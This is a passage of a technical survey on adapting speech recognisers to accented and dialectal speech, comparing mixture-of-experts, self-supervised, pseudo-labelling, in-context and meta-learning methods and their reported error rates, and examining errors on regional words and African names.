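The system in *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, called MoE-CTC, learns to choose experts from the audio. It starts from FastConformer, an encoder that combines attention with convolution, and inserts a group of five experts after the 4th, 8th and 12th layers. Each expert is a small two-layer network, and each corresponds to one of the five seen accents in MCV-ACCENT. Training has two stages. In the first, the model uses accent labels, and each group of experts works as follows:

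1. **Router.** The router averages the encoder's vectors over the whole recording and computes a score s_j for each expert. It converts the scores into weights g_j that add up to 1. Only the two experts with the highest weights contribute.
2. **Accent bias.** The training program adds 2 to the score of the expert that corresponds to the speaker's accent a, so that

   g_j = exp(s_j + 2·[j = a]) / Σ_k exp(s_k + 2·[k = a])

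   where the square bracket equals 1 for that expert and 0 for the others. If all five scores were equal, this would raise the expert's weight from 20% to 65%. An extra loss, L_accent, also trains the router to identify the accent.
3. **Per-expert CTC loss.** Each expert has its own output layer, which makes a guess at the transcript. Comparing the guess with the correct transcript gives a CTC loss for that expert.
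4. **Feedback.** The model converts the experts' guesses back into vectors, weights them by g_j and adds them to the encoder's vectors. Later layers can then build on an early guess at the words.

The per-expert losses enter the training objective in proportion to the router's weights:

L_local = Σ_ℓ Σ_j g_j^(ℓ) L_CTC^(ℓ,j)

where ℓ runs over the three groups and j over the experts in each. Suppose two experts have losses of 40 and 60 on a recording. With equal weights, they contribute 50 to the total. If the router gives the better expert 80% of the weight, they contribute 44. This trains the router to prefer the expert that transcribes a recording best, whichever accent that expert started with.

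The full objective is

L = L_CTC + β L_local + γ L_accent

where L_CTC is the loss on the model's final output, β is 1/30 and γ is 0.1.

In the second stage, the researchers remove the accent bias and L_accent, and train for 20 more passes through the data. The router then chooses experts without accent labels, as it will for new speakers, and learns only from transcription errors.

The next table shows what each component contributed to the large model. The researchers pretrained every version on 960 hours of audiobooks, then fine-tuned it on 100 hours of the five seen accents. The figures are average WERs.

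| Large model | Five seen accents | Nine unseen accents |
|---|---|---|
| FastConformer | 6.9% | 17.3% |
| With extra CTC losses but no experts | 6.9% | 16.8% |
| With experts, no accent labels | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| With experts and accent labels | 5.9% | 14.2% |
| MoE-CTC | 5.5% | 12.5% |

Of the 4.8-point improvement on unseen accents, 1.9 points came from adding experts without labels, 1.2 from training with accent labels and 1.7 from the per-expert CTC losses. Speakers from Malaysia, Hong Kong, the Philippines and Singapore gained most, between 6 and 9 points each. Indian and African speakers gained less than 2.

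The router's behaviour helps explain how this carries over to new accents. In a 76-million-parameter version, the router in the last group gave the highest weight to the expert matching the speaker's accent label for 72% of recordings before the label-free stage and 66% afterwards. It often sent Canadian speakers to the US expert and Scottish speakers to the English one. WER on seen accents still fell during the label-free stage, so the best expert for a recording is not always the one with the matching label.

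Telling the large model the true accent lowered its WER on seen accents only from 5.5% to 5.3%. Unlike in MAS-LoRA, using only the matching expert did not hurt. This may be because MoE-CTC's fine-tuning data included 2.7 to 64 hours of speech per accent, and its experts sit on top of an encoder trained on all five accents.

Adding three experts trained on a random fifth of the recordings from all the seen accents reduced WER on unseen accents from 12.5% to 12.3%. Replacing the experts' separate output layers with the final output layer raised WER to 14.5%, which cancelled the benefit of the per-expert losses.

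### Why the reported gains range from 2.6% to 29.3%

The paper's headline figure, a relative WER reduction of up to 29.3%, comes from the small model on seen accents, where WER fell from 13.3% to 9.4%. That version of MoE-CTC also has 30% more parameters than the plain model (16.6 million against 12.8 million). On unseen accents, the largest reduction was 27.8%, with the large model. The gains over the codebook systems, which had the best earlier results on this benchmark, are much smaller. All WERs in this table are for unseen accents.

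| MoE-CTC version | Training | Compared with | WER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 132 million parameters | Audiobooks, then 100 hours of accented speech | FastConformer, 116 million | 17.3% → 12.5% | 27.8% |
| 47 million | 100 hours of accented speech | FastConformer, 47 million | 23.7% → 22.3% | 5.9% |
| 47 million | 100 hours of accented speech | 2023 codebooks | 22.9% → 22.3% | 2.6% |
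| 76 million | 600 hours of accented speech | FastConformer, 77 million | 9.52% → 8.65% | 9.1% |
| 76 million | 600 hours of accented speech | 2024 codebooks | 9.19% → 8.65% | 5.9% |

Most of the difference seems to come from pretraining on audiobooks. Without it, the gain over a plain model of the same size was 5.9%. With it, even the medium MoE-CTC (33 million parameters) reduced WER from 19.8% to 16.5%, or about 17%, though it was somewhat larger than its plain counterpart. The researchers conclude that 100 hours of speech are too few to train the experts well from scratch. The 9.1% gain with 600 hours supports this.

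Part of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. The codebooks had already removed some of a plain model's errors, so MoE-CTC had fewer left to remove. The codebook systems also used a decoder and beam search, while MoE-CTC took the most probable symbol at each step. The 2024 system also had a pretrained encoder, which the 76-million-parameter MoE-CTC lacked. The 5.9% may therefore understate what the experts add.

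The comparisons with codebooks weight each accent by its number of test recordings, while the results for the large model weight all nine accents equally. This accounts for little of the difference in results. Weighted by recordings, the large model's reduction in WER would be 25% (from about 15.6% to 11.8%) instead of 27.8%.

That weighting also allows a comparison between pretrained versions of both methods, each fine-tuned on the same 100 hours. WER on unseen accents was 11.9% for the 2024 codebooks (76 million parameters) and about 11.8% for the large MoE-CTC (132 million). This comparison isn't clean either, because the codebook system had the advantage of pretraining on untranscribed Common Voice audio in the same five accents. Still, the two methods end up almost level, which a developer would not expect from the 27.8% alone.

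### Experts for kinds of sound

An accent usually changes some kinds of sound more than others, and the same change can occur in several accents. Vietnamese and Mandarin speakers, for example, may both weaken the "t" at the end of "right". An expert on such consonants could learn from the Mandarin speakers and help with the Vietnamese ones. Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, built a system on this idea, called MoPE-LoRA. It has six LoRA experts, one each for these categories:

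- vowels
- stops, such as "t" and "b"
- fricatives, such as "s" and "v"
- affricates, such as the "ch" of "chin"
- nasals, such as "m"
- liquids and glides, such as "l" and "w"

A new accent needs no new expert, because its speakers use the same broad kinds of sound. The router makes a separate decision for every short stretch of audio, whereas MoE-CTC makes one per recording. It combines two sources of information:

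p = β p_sup + (1 − β) p_learn

p_sup comes from a separate, frozen phoneme recogniser, which identifies the current sound and assigns all the weight to the matching expert. If its confidence is low, or the speaker is silent, p_sup spreads the weight evenly. p_learn comes from a small network trained with the experts. Training also adjusts β, which starts at about 0.62. The two experts with the highest weights then modify the query, key and value matrices, each with a rank-8 update. Using two experts at a time lets the model handle the transition from a vowel to a consonant.

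Dahal and colleagues adapted a 13-million-parameter Conformer and tested it on L2-ARCTIC, using new speakers and sentences but accents that appeared in training. WER was 12.8% with full fine-tuning, 11.3% with the best single LoRA and 10.4% with MoPE-LoRA. MoPE-LoRA's six experts add about 0.6 million parameters, not counting the phoneme recogniser.

It is doubtful that the experts specialise in their categories. The phoneme recogniser, trained on audiobooks, identified the right category for only 36% of the stretches of accented speech (33% for vowels). Choosing at random among six categories would give about 17%. Some of these mistakes may be timing errors, because a CTC model can output a sound slightly before or after the speaker makes it. Still, the "vowel expert" must have trained on many consonants. The improvement could come from having six experts and a flexible router, whatever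 the categories. Training six experts without phoneme labels would test this, but the paper does not report such an experiment.

The paper also compares MoPE-LoRA's WER of 10.4% with MAS-LoRA's 11.8%, but Bagat and colleagues got the MAS-LoRA result by adapting Whisper small, so the gap cannot show which kind of expert is better.

Dahal and colleagues tested unseen accents on L2-ARCTIC by leaving one accent out of training at a time. The table gives the WER for each left-out accent.

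| Left-out accent | No fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | Single LoRA | MoPE-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 29.24% | 21.79% | 19.97% | 18.14% |
| Mandarin | 20.56% | 14.25% | 13.05% | 11.76% |
| Arabic | 17.98% | 12.48% | 10.87% | 9.56% |
| Spanish | 17.08% | 11.88% | 10.41% | 9.21% |
| Korean | 13.47% | 7.90% | 6.66% | 5.21% |
| Hindi | 9.28% | 7.21% | 7.34% | 6.01% |
| Mean | 17.93% | 12.58% | 11.38% | 9.98% |

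MoPE-LoRA had the lowest WER on all six accents. Its average WER was 1.4 points below the single LoRA's, a relative reduction of 12.3%. MAS-LoRA's gain over a single LoRA was much smaller in its own leave-one-out test.

The test on unseen accents differs from the one on familiar accents in some way that the paper does not explain. It was easier for the unadapted Conformer, which had a WER of 17.93% on unseen accents and 30.82% on familiar ones. The model's weights were identical in both tests, so the recordings or the scoring must have changed.

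The test sentences may also overlap with the training data, because L2-ARCTIC's speakers all read the same ones. The researchers say they kept the training and test sentences apart for the test on familiar accents, but for the test on unseen accents they say only that they excluded the accent. If they kept all the sentences in training, the models had already trained on the exact wording that the new speakers read.

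Full fine-tuning gives some reason to suspect that the Conformer's training and test sentences overlapped. It lowered the Conformer's WER on left-out accents from 17.93% to 12.58%, but raised Whisper's in the experiments of Bagat and colleagues, who kept training and test sentences separate. This is only a hint, because the two models differ in many other ways. Any overlap would have helped the single LoRA as well as MoPE-LoRA, so it would not by itself explain MoPE-LoRA's 1.4-point lead. It could still have contributed, because six experts have more capacity than one LoRA to memorise sentences.

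## Adapting from a few recordings or from unlabelled speech

MAS-LoRA, MoE-CTC and MoPE-LoRA learn from hours of transcribed accented speech, but for many accents developers have only untranscribed audio or a few clips from one user. They can continue self-supervised training on the untranscribed audio, or transcribe it with an existing recogniser and train on the result. If they have a few transcribed clips, they can add them to the model's input or fine-tune briefly on them.

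### Continuing self-supervised training on accented audio

Bhatia, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Stop Self-Supervision*, adapted the large version of HuBERT to four accents without any accented transcripts. In wav2vec 2.0's pretraining, the network picks a hidden sound out of a set of decoys. HuBERT instead predicts a label for each hidden stretch of audio. A clustering program assigns the labels beforehand by grouping similar sounds. The loss is

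L = −Σ_{t∈M} log p(z_t | X̃)

where M is the set of hidden positions, z_t is the cluster label at position t, and X̃ is the audio with those positions masked. Training has three stages:

1. HuBERT's developers pretrained it on 60,000 hours of audiobooks.
2. Bhatia and colleagues continued with the same loss and clusters on 7 to 31 hours of untranscribed speech in one accent.
3. They froze the encoder and trained a small output network with CTC on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks.

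In the second stage, they updated either the whole encoder or only a set of residual adapters, one after each of HuBERT's 24 Transformer layers. Each adapter passes the layer's output through two matrices and adds the result back to it. With 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the adapters have about 50 million parameters, or 16% of HuBERT's 317 million. The table shows the relative reduction in WER.

| Accent | Untranscribed audio | WER before | Reduction, adapters only | Reduction, whole encoder |
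|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 31.4 hours | 24.8% | 23.9% | 27.2% |
| Scottish | 6.6 hours | 52.0% | 28.5% | 27.8% |
| German | 30.2 hours | not reported | 17.7% | 22.8% |
| Chinese | 29.3 hours | not reported | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| Mean | | | 22.7% | 25.1% |

The paper calls all four accents non-native, although most Scottish people speak English as their first language. Halving the adapters' inner width lowered the reduction for Indian speakers to 19.8%, and doubling the width barely increased the reduction.

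The Indian and Scottish audio came from Common Voice, and so did the test recordings. When Bhatia and colleagues tested the Indian adapters on two other collections of Indian speech, the reduction was 12.6% on one and 6.7% on the other, a set of conversations. Updating the whole encoder gave reductions of 19.5% and 8.9%. (These figures follow the paper's table; its text attributes the lower pair to the whole encoder.) The researchers credit these gains to the accent, the only thing the training and test recordings had in common. By the same reasoning, much of the 23.9% reduction on Common Voice probably came from matching that collection's speakers, microphones or prompts.

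### Testing the encoder directly with ABX-Accent

WER depends on the output network and language model as well as the encoder. An ABX test measures how well the encoder alone separates speech sounds. For example, A and X might be recordings of "bap" and B a recording of "bop". The encoder makes an error if its vectors for X are closer to those for B than to those for A. The ABX score is the error rate over many such triples, so guessing would score 50%. In the across-speaker version, X comes from a different person than A and B, so the encoder does well only if it represents a sound similarly in different voices.

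*Benchmarking Fast Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Speech Units* (San Roman, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) builds the ABX-Accent benchmark from recordings of ten English accents. Nine have fewer than ten hours of untranscribed training audio, and British English has 15 hours. The test set has two hours per accent from 12 speakers.

The researchers pretrained a baseline encoder on LibriSpeech with contrastive predictive coding, an older method in which the network predicts upcoming sounds instead of hidden ones. They then continued training on the accented audio, mixing in LibriSpeech to limit forgetting. In some versions they added domain normalisation, which rescales each layer's output using statistics from the accent's own recordings. They trained only the rescaling at first, then the whole encoder.

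| Encoder | Average ABX error |
|---|---|
| Trained only on the accented audio | 17.9% |
| Pretrained on LibriSpeech | 16.1% |
| Continued training, one model per accent | 14.7% |
| Continued training, one model for all accents | 13.8% |
| With domain normalisation, one model per accent | 14.0% |
| With domain normalisation, one model for all accents | 12.3% |

The best version achieved a 23.6% relative reduction in error. According to the paper's text, specialised models did better on average, but in its results the shared models did. Specialised models did better for some accents. For Russian speakers, the specialised model with domain normalisation had an error of 9.9%, compared with 12.1% for the shared model.

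ABX error fell from 14.2% to 9.0% for Chinese speakers but did not improve for Americans. Canadian speakers had an error of 20.3% before adaptation, almost the highest of the ten, although their accent is close to the American speech that dominates LibriSpeech. Recording conditions may therefore affect the scores as much as accent does. The method also requires the accent of each test recording to be known. San Roman and colleagues do not report WER, so it is unclear how much a 3.8-point drop in ABX error would improve a recogniser.

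### Training on a recogniser's own transcripts

In pseudo-labelling, one recogniser (the teacher) transcribes the audio and another (the student) is fine-tuned on those transcripts as if they were correct, so it also learns the teacher's mistakes. In an example from African-accented English in *Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the teacher transcribed "survived" as "as a vif", and the student later transcribed "survives" as "is a vice".

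To correct such errors, they fine-tuned the student twice on other accents that did have transcripts, once with the real transcripts and once with the teacher's. The difference in weights is a correction, which they added to the student trained on the new accents:

τ = θ_real − θ_pseudo

θ_corrected = θ_new + λτ

λ sets the strength of the correction. Lin and colleagues took ten accents from AfriSpeech-200, used five as the source of the correction and five as the new accents, and then swapped the two groups. The table gives the average WER when the teacher and student were the same size.

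| Fine-tuning | Whisper tiny | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106.5% | 54.9% |
| Real transcripts of the five other accents | 88.2% | 48.6% |
| Teacher's transcripts of the new accents | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Teacher's transcripts, corrected | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| Real transcripts of the new accents | 62.6% | 41.0% |

The headline 35% improvement is for Whisper tiny, where training with the correction beat training on real transcripts of the new accents. Much of that improvement may come from suppressing invented words. On Twi-accented speech, the corrected model inserted 262 extra words, compared with 670 for the model trained on real transcripts. Whisper small gained only 2.2 points from the correction. Without the correction, training on the teacher's transcripts did little better than training on real transcripts of five other accents.

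A better teacher did not always make the correction more useful. With Whisper large as teacher and small as student, the correction raised the average WER from 45.0% to 45.4%. Lin and colleagues then computed a separate correction for each of eight groups of similar voices and averaged them, which lowered the WER to 41.9%.

Another option is to discard the worst transcripts. Lei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation*, transcribed each recording up to 28 times, slightly altering the audio's pitch and speed or the model's weights. They kept a new transcript only if, compared with the original, it had a lower error rate, as estimated by a separate network, and matched the meaning of the audio more closely.

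Training wav2vec 2.0 on unfiltered machine transcripts of 30,000 Indian English recordings raised its WER from 12.0% to 12.5%. Training on only the 1,500 or so recordings left after filtering lowered it to 10.9%, compared with 10.5% for training on real transcripts of all 30,000. The training and test audio came from the same corpus.

In a harder test, the researchers adapted the model to L2-ARCTIC using recordings from VCTK, a different English corpus. Unfiltered transcripts raised WER from 15.3% to 17.2%. Filtered ones left it almost unchanged at 15.2%, so filtering prevented harm but could not make up for the accents missing from VCTK. Even VCTK's real transcripts raised WER to 16.4%, so the recordings were a poor match for L2-ARCTIC.

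### Examples at test time

Speech in-context learning adapts a recogniser without changing its weights. The developer joins a few example recordings to the front of the new one and gives the decoder their transcripts, as if it had already produced them. The decoder then continues with the new recording:

y = Dec(Enc([x₁; …; x_k; x]), [y₁; …; y_k])

where x₁ to x_k are the example recordings, y₁ to y_k are their transcripts, and x is the new recording. This avoids forgetting, because the original model stays the same. But the examples take up space in the input, and Whisper processes only 30 seconds of audio at a time.

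Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Whisper Perform Speech-Based In-Context Learning?*, tested Whisper on single words from the Chongqing and Guangzhou dialects of Chinese. Giving it four examples from the same speaker lowered WER by a relative 32.3% on average, compared with telling it only that the language was Chinese. With the large model, WER fell from 68.7% to 51.0% on Chongqing words and from 66.2% to 28.8% on Guangzhou words.

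On telephone conversations, in-context examples, which were still single words, reduced WER by an average of 12.8%. Fine-tuning the large model with LoRA on the dialect words worked better, with a WER of 51.0% for Chongqing and 21.8% for Guangzhou, compared with 53.3% and 30.7% for in-context examples.

Speech language models accept longer inputs, which can alternate recordings with transcripts. Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, gave Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal up to 12 examples, about 50 seconds of speech. They report that this reduced WER by an average of 1.2 points (19.7% relative).

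| Corpus | No examples | One example | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-Arctic, mostly US speakers | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 6.5% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Hispanic-English Corpus | 12.7% | 9.5% | 9.3% |

The L2 speakers gained less than the average suggests. On L2-ARCTIC, 12 examples lowered WER by only 0.3 points. The gain on the Hispanic-English Corpus came almost entirely from one of its seven speakers, whose WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%. For the other six, it fell from about 4.2% to 4.0%.

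A single example made WER on L2-ARCTIC much worse, perhaps because the model had not yet learned the task format. Adding the word "Transcription:" before each example's transcript lowered WER on L2-ARCTIC by up to 0.9 points, more than the 12 examples did.

*In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2026) compares different kinds of example on L2-ARCTIC, using six models that include Whisper, Phi-4 Multimodal and Qwen3-ASR. The table covers the format that puts all the recordings before all the transcripts, which worked with every model.

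| Examples | Whisper large v2 | Qwen3-ASR | Phi-4 Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| One random clip from another speaker | 7.3% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Four random clips from the same speaker | 6.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| Four clips from the same speaker with similar wording | 6.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |

To find clips with similar wording, the researchers transcribed the new recording once without examples and looked for clips that shared its less common words. *TICL* (2025) describes a similar method. The researchers' selection lowered WER by 17% to 23% across the six models relative to no examples. Part of the gain probably comes from vocabulary, since the examples can show how to spell an unusual word in the new recording. The method also requires many transcribed clips from the speaker, so a new user who has recorded only four sentences should expect results closer to those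 for random clips.

### Training a model to adapt quickly

Meta-learning trains a starting point that can adapt to a new accent in a few steps. In the best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), each round of training rehearses that adaptation. For every training accent i, the program takes a trial step on some of the recordings:

θ_i′ = θ − α ∇L_i^train(θ)

It then measures the loss of the adapted weights θ_i′ on other recordings of the accent, and updates the original weights to reduce it:

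θ ← θ − β Σ_i ∇L_i^val(θ_i′)

Here α and β are learning rates. MAML minimises the loss the weights would have after a step of fine-tuning, whereas ordinary training minimises their current loss.

In *Learning Fast Adaptation on Cross-Accented Speech Recognition*, Winata, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2020) pretrained a small recogniser on audiobooks, then trained it on five Common Voice accents, from Australia, England, Ireland, New Zealand and the US. They then fine-tuned it on each of five new accents, from Africa, Hong Kong, India, the Philippines and Singapore. The table gives WER averaged over the new accents.

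| Share of the new accent's training recordings | Ordinary training | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 43.3% |
| 5% | 43.1% | 41.6% |
| 25% | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| All | 40.2% | 38.4% |

MAML was better throughout, but its lead only grew from 1.7 points before any fine-tuning to 1.9 points at the end, so it gave a better starting point without adapting much faster. Fine-tuning it on one to ten recordings of about four seconds each brought no improvement. The 5% share ranged from about two minutes of speech for Singapore to over an hour for India.

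Simpler methods can do as well as meta-learning. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *A meta learning scheme for fast accent domain expansion*, adapted a Mandarin recogniser to speakers from 11 provinces, whose accents were already in its training data. MAML, a meta-learning method, and ordinary fine-tuning with part of the model frozen both reduced CER on accented speech from 9.03% to 8.69%. On standard Mandarin, CER was 8.46% with MAML and 8.52% with fine-tuning.

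MAML also takes a lot of computation, because it needs two rounds of gradient calculation. According to *SMILE* (2024), training Whisper large v2 with it typically takes more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor has.

Some newer work combines meta-learning with in-context examples by training a model on inputs that include such examples. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Personalizer*, did this for dysarthric speech, which is caused by difficulty controlling the speech muscles. WER was 13.9%, compared with 17.5% for models not adapted to the speaker. *MetaSICL* (2026) reports gains from similar training on children's speech and on languages with little data. Neither result shows how well the approach works for accents.

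### Learning the speaker or learning the accent

When a few recordings from one person improve recognition of that person's speech, the model may have learned the individual voice, the accent, or something else, such as the sound of the microphone. In *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, Katkov and Liotta (2026) tested whether the gains depend on training separately for each speaker by comparing one LoRA per speaker with a shared LoRA trained on the same speakers' combined recordings. The table shows the reduction in WER, in percentage points, for two groups of Common Voice speakers: the 10% with the highest WER before adaptation, and those in the middle of the range.

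| Whisper model | Highest-WER speakers, shared LoRA | Highest-WER speakers, own LoRA | Middle speakers, shared LoRA | Middle speakers, own LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 12.6 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| base | 10.9 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| small | 8.1 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| medium | 6.7 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The shared LoRA did better than separate LoRAs in every case. It also did better with Whisper small on European Parliament speeches, lowering WER from 11.1% to 8.7%, compared with 10.4% for separate LoRAs. Neither kind helped much on LibriSpeech, where WER was already low.

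The comparison doesn't show that individual voices are unimportant, because the shared LoRA also trained on the test speakers' own recordings. It could still learn their voices, and it had more data because it trained on many other speakers too. The comparison also doesn't show that the shared part of the gain comes from accent, because Katkov and Liotta grouped the recordings by speaker rather than accent, and speakers in one collection also share its prompts and transcription style.

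The size of the gains for the highest-WER speakers is less certain than the ranking of the two methods. Katkov and Liotta chose these speakers by their WER on the same recordings they used to measure the gains. If Whisper had hallucinated text in a few of those recordings, almost any change to the model might have removed it.

Experiments that use recordings from other speakers of the same variety separate the two effects better. When Wang and colleagues gave Whisper large four examples from another speaker of the dialect, WER on single words was 52.9% for Chongqing and 30.5% for Guangzhou. With examples from the same speaker, it was 49.7% and 27.3%. Another speaker's examples gave more than four-fifths of the improvement that same-speaker examples gave over telling Whisper only the language. But these dialects have their own vocabulary, so the examples may have helped with words as well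 as pronunciation.

With Phi-4 Multimodal, the better source of examples depended on how many the model was given. With four to six, WER was 4.5% using the speaker's own recordings and 5.6% using those of another speaker of the same variety. With ten to twelve, the other speaker's recordings were slightly better, at 4.3% against 4.5%. These averages include native US speakers, so they are not specific to unfamiliar accents.

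Shibano and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on L2-ARCTIC roughly separate the benefit of training on the test accent from that of training on the test speakers. Compared with training on other accents only, adding different speakers of the test accent lowered WER by about 0.7 points, and adding the test speakers themselves lowered it by about another 0.7. With only four speakers per accent, neither figure is precise.

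## Names and regional words the recogniser has not met

Fine-tuning, accent-invariant training and adapters help a recogniser handle unfamiliar pronunciations, but they may not help with unfamiliar words, such as regional terms, surnames and street names.

Researchers can separate the effects of accent and dialect by having people read both standard and dialect text. Ashraf, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Bulbul*, had speakers from 11 Arab countries read formal Arabic in their own accents and sentences in their own dialects. The most accurate of 12 systems, a version of Meta's Omnilingual ASR, had a WER of 13.3% on the formal Arabic and 41.7% on the dialects. For Algerians the two figures were 8.9% and 56.1%, and for Palestinians 10.2% and 17.8%.

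The comparison is imperfect because only a few people recorded the formal text, and its sentences were three times as long, which gives a recogniser more context. Some of the dialects also have no settled spelling, so part of the 41.7% may come from spelling differences. Still, the gap is so large that accent alone is unlikely to explain most of the errors on dialect.

### How a recogniser spells a word

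Whisper and many other recognisers output word pieces, which range from single letters to whole common words. A program chooses the pieces in advance, usually by repeatedly merging the letter sequences that occur together most often in a large body of text. Because the pieces include single letters, the recogniser can in principle spell any word.

A speech recogniser often fails on words absent from its training data. Huber and Waibel (2025), in *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition*, give two reasons. The network learns from its training transcripts which words are likely, and names often break the usual rules linking spelling to sound.

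Suppose a Nigerian speaker says the name "Ifeadigo", and the decoder has to build it from four pieces. If it gives each piece a probability of 30%, the whole name gets 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If the more familiar "Diego" is a single piece with a probability of 5%, it is about six times as probable, so a search for the most probable transcript will choose it. Fine-tuning on Nigerian speech can reduce the decoder's uncertainty about the sounds. But if the name never occurs in the fine-tuning transcripts, fine-tuning does little to teach the decoder that sequence of pieces.

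In *AfriNames*, Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) tested recognisers on a sentence that begins "Ifeadigo has been living at Kaduna". Microsoft's Azure service returned only "if you're diego". The researchers suspect that a language model pushed the output towards familiar words, but Microsoft does not publish the system's design. A wav2vec 2.0 model, which uses CTC, wrote "fia digo" and "cadna", which are closer to the sounds but still wrong.

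Older recognisers handled new words differently. They searched for the word sequence Y that maximises

P(X | Y) P(Y)

where P(X | Y) measures how well the audio X fits the words, and P(Y) comes from a language model. The search covered a fixed list of words, and a pronunciation dictionary, often built by hand, gave the sounds of each. The recogniser could never output a word missing from the list, but an engineer could add one by entering its pronunciation and giving it a probability in the language model. The dictionary could also hold accent variants, such as "accept" with and without its final "t". The drawback is that someone has to supply the variants for every word and every accent. End-to-end recognisers such as Whisper have no dictionary to edit.

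### Regional words in German and African American English

Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, measured how well a recogniser handles regional words. Their recordings were children's bedtime stories from a Bavarian broadcaster, read by 19 speakers of Franconian, Bavarian and Swabian dialects. An annotator transcribed each sentence twice, once as spoken and once in Standard German. Whisper large v3 had a word error rate of 31% on the dialect stories when scored against the Standard German transcripts, compared with 9% on stories read in Standard German.

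The researchers then compared the two transcripts word by word for about 4,200 words and checked Whisper's output for each kind of difference. The table gives the three kinds most relevant here.

| Dialect word compared with Standard German | Share of words | Whisper matched the standard | Valid alternative | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 45% | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Different sound or word form | 47% | 75% | 5% | 20% |
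| Different choice of word | 2% | 8% | 30% | 63% |

Whisper usually recognised familiar words in unfamiliar pronunciations, but it made errors on 63% of dialect-specific word choices, in a sample of only about 80 words. Because such words are rare, they account for well under a tenth of Whisper's errors, while differences in sound or form account for about half. A method that fixed every pronunciation error and no vocabulary errors would therefore greatly improve WER on these stories. The proportions vary by place and by method of counting. In Serditova and Tang's Newcastle interviews, vocabulary caused about a fifth of the errors they could tie to the dialect.

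The output method also made a difference. Whisper's transcripts of the dialect stories were nearly always closer to the Standard German version than to the dialect version. The larger of two XLS-R models, which use CTC, was closer to the dialect, with a CER of 26% against the dialect transcripts and 33% against the standard ones. Whisper's output suits Standard German subtitles, but a linguist recording regional words would prefer the CTC output.

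A version of Whisper fine-tuned on Swiss German did worse than the original on nearly all the dialects in the stories. It did slightly better only on Swabian, which is related to Swiss German, and only when Blaschke and colleagues scored its output against the dialect spelling.

A language model can help when an accent makes one word sound like another. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) transcribed interviews with 68 people from Washington, DC, in the CORAAL corpus. They used wav2vec 2.0 with and without a language model that predicts each word from the four before it. They looked at words that speakers often shorten, such as "cold" without its "d", and "-ing" words that speakers end with an "n" sound.

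An error counted as a sound-alike error if the output was one speech sound away from what the speaker said. Without the language model, these made up 7.9% of the errors on the words studied (1,006 of 12,734). With it, they made up 3.3% (277 of 8,283). The number of sound-alike errors fell by 72%, while the number of other errors fell by 32%.

This gain probably overstates how much a language model would help with new speakers, because Mojarad and Tang trained theirs on transcripts that included the test interviews, so it had already processed the words and phrases it had to predict. The gain shows that having the right vocabulary in the training text helps, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle words missing from that text. Shortened pronunciations still caused slightly more errors than full ones, with or without the language model.

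### African names

*AfriNames* was an early attempt to teach a recogniser African names through fine-tuning. Olatunji and colleagues built the training sentences as follows:

1. A program found the names of people, places and organisations in English text from Wikipedia and African news sites, and blanked them out.
2. The researchers picked 140 of these sentences in which an African name would sound natural.
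3. A program filled the blanks at random from a list of about 100,000 African names and a list of African cities. It did this 200 times, producing 28,000 sentences.
4. African volunteers and paid contributors recorded these sentences along with more than 100,000 ordinary ones.

The resulting recordings are part of AfriSpeech-200, which the researchers used to fine-tune Whisper medium and XLSR-53. The table gives WER for test sentences with no names and for 229 with African names. The last column gives CER for the African names alone.

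| Model | WER, no names | WER, African names | CER, names alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium, original | 20.6% | 48.8% | 91.3% |
| Whisper medium, fine-tuned | 17.2% | 10.8% | 70.4% |
| XLSR-53, original | 44.7% | 61.7% | 96.5% |
| XLSR-53, fine-tuned | 21.1% | 21.2% | 81.6% |

Fine-tuning removed 78% of Whisper's word errors on sentences with African names, but only 23% of the character errors in the names themselves. After fine-tuning, Whisper also did better on sentences with African names than on sentences without names. The most likely explanation is that it had learned the 140 sentence patterns, since each recurs up to 200 times and the study does not describe keeping any out of training.

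The CER figures are probably too high because the program the researchers used to find names in each transcript can miss badly misspelled ones. The improvement on names may still be real. Because there are so many possible names, many of those in the test probably never occurred in training, although parts of names, such as the Igbo "chukwu", recur. In the sentence about Ifeadigo, the fine-tuned Whisper spelled "Ifeadigo", "Kaduna" and "Chiamaka" correctly, but split the surname "Orajimetochukwu" in two and misspelled it.

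Newer general-purpose systems still do badly on African names. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* includes a later collection of short recordings of names, spoken commands and numbers. On the whole collection, 14 of 19 systems had a WER above 40%. On the names alone, the WERs of the 17 general-purpose systems ranged from 60.1% for Amazon's service to 84.9% for Google's Chirp 3.

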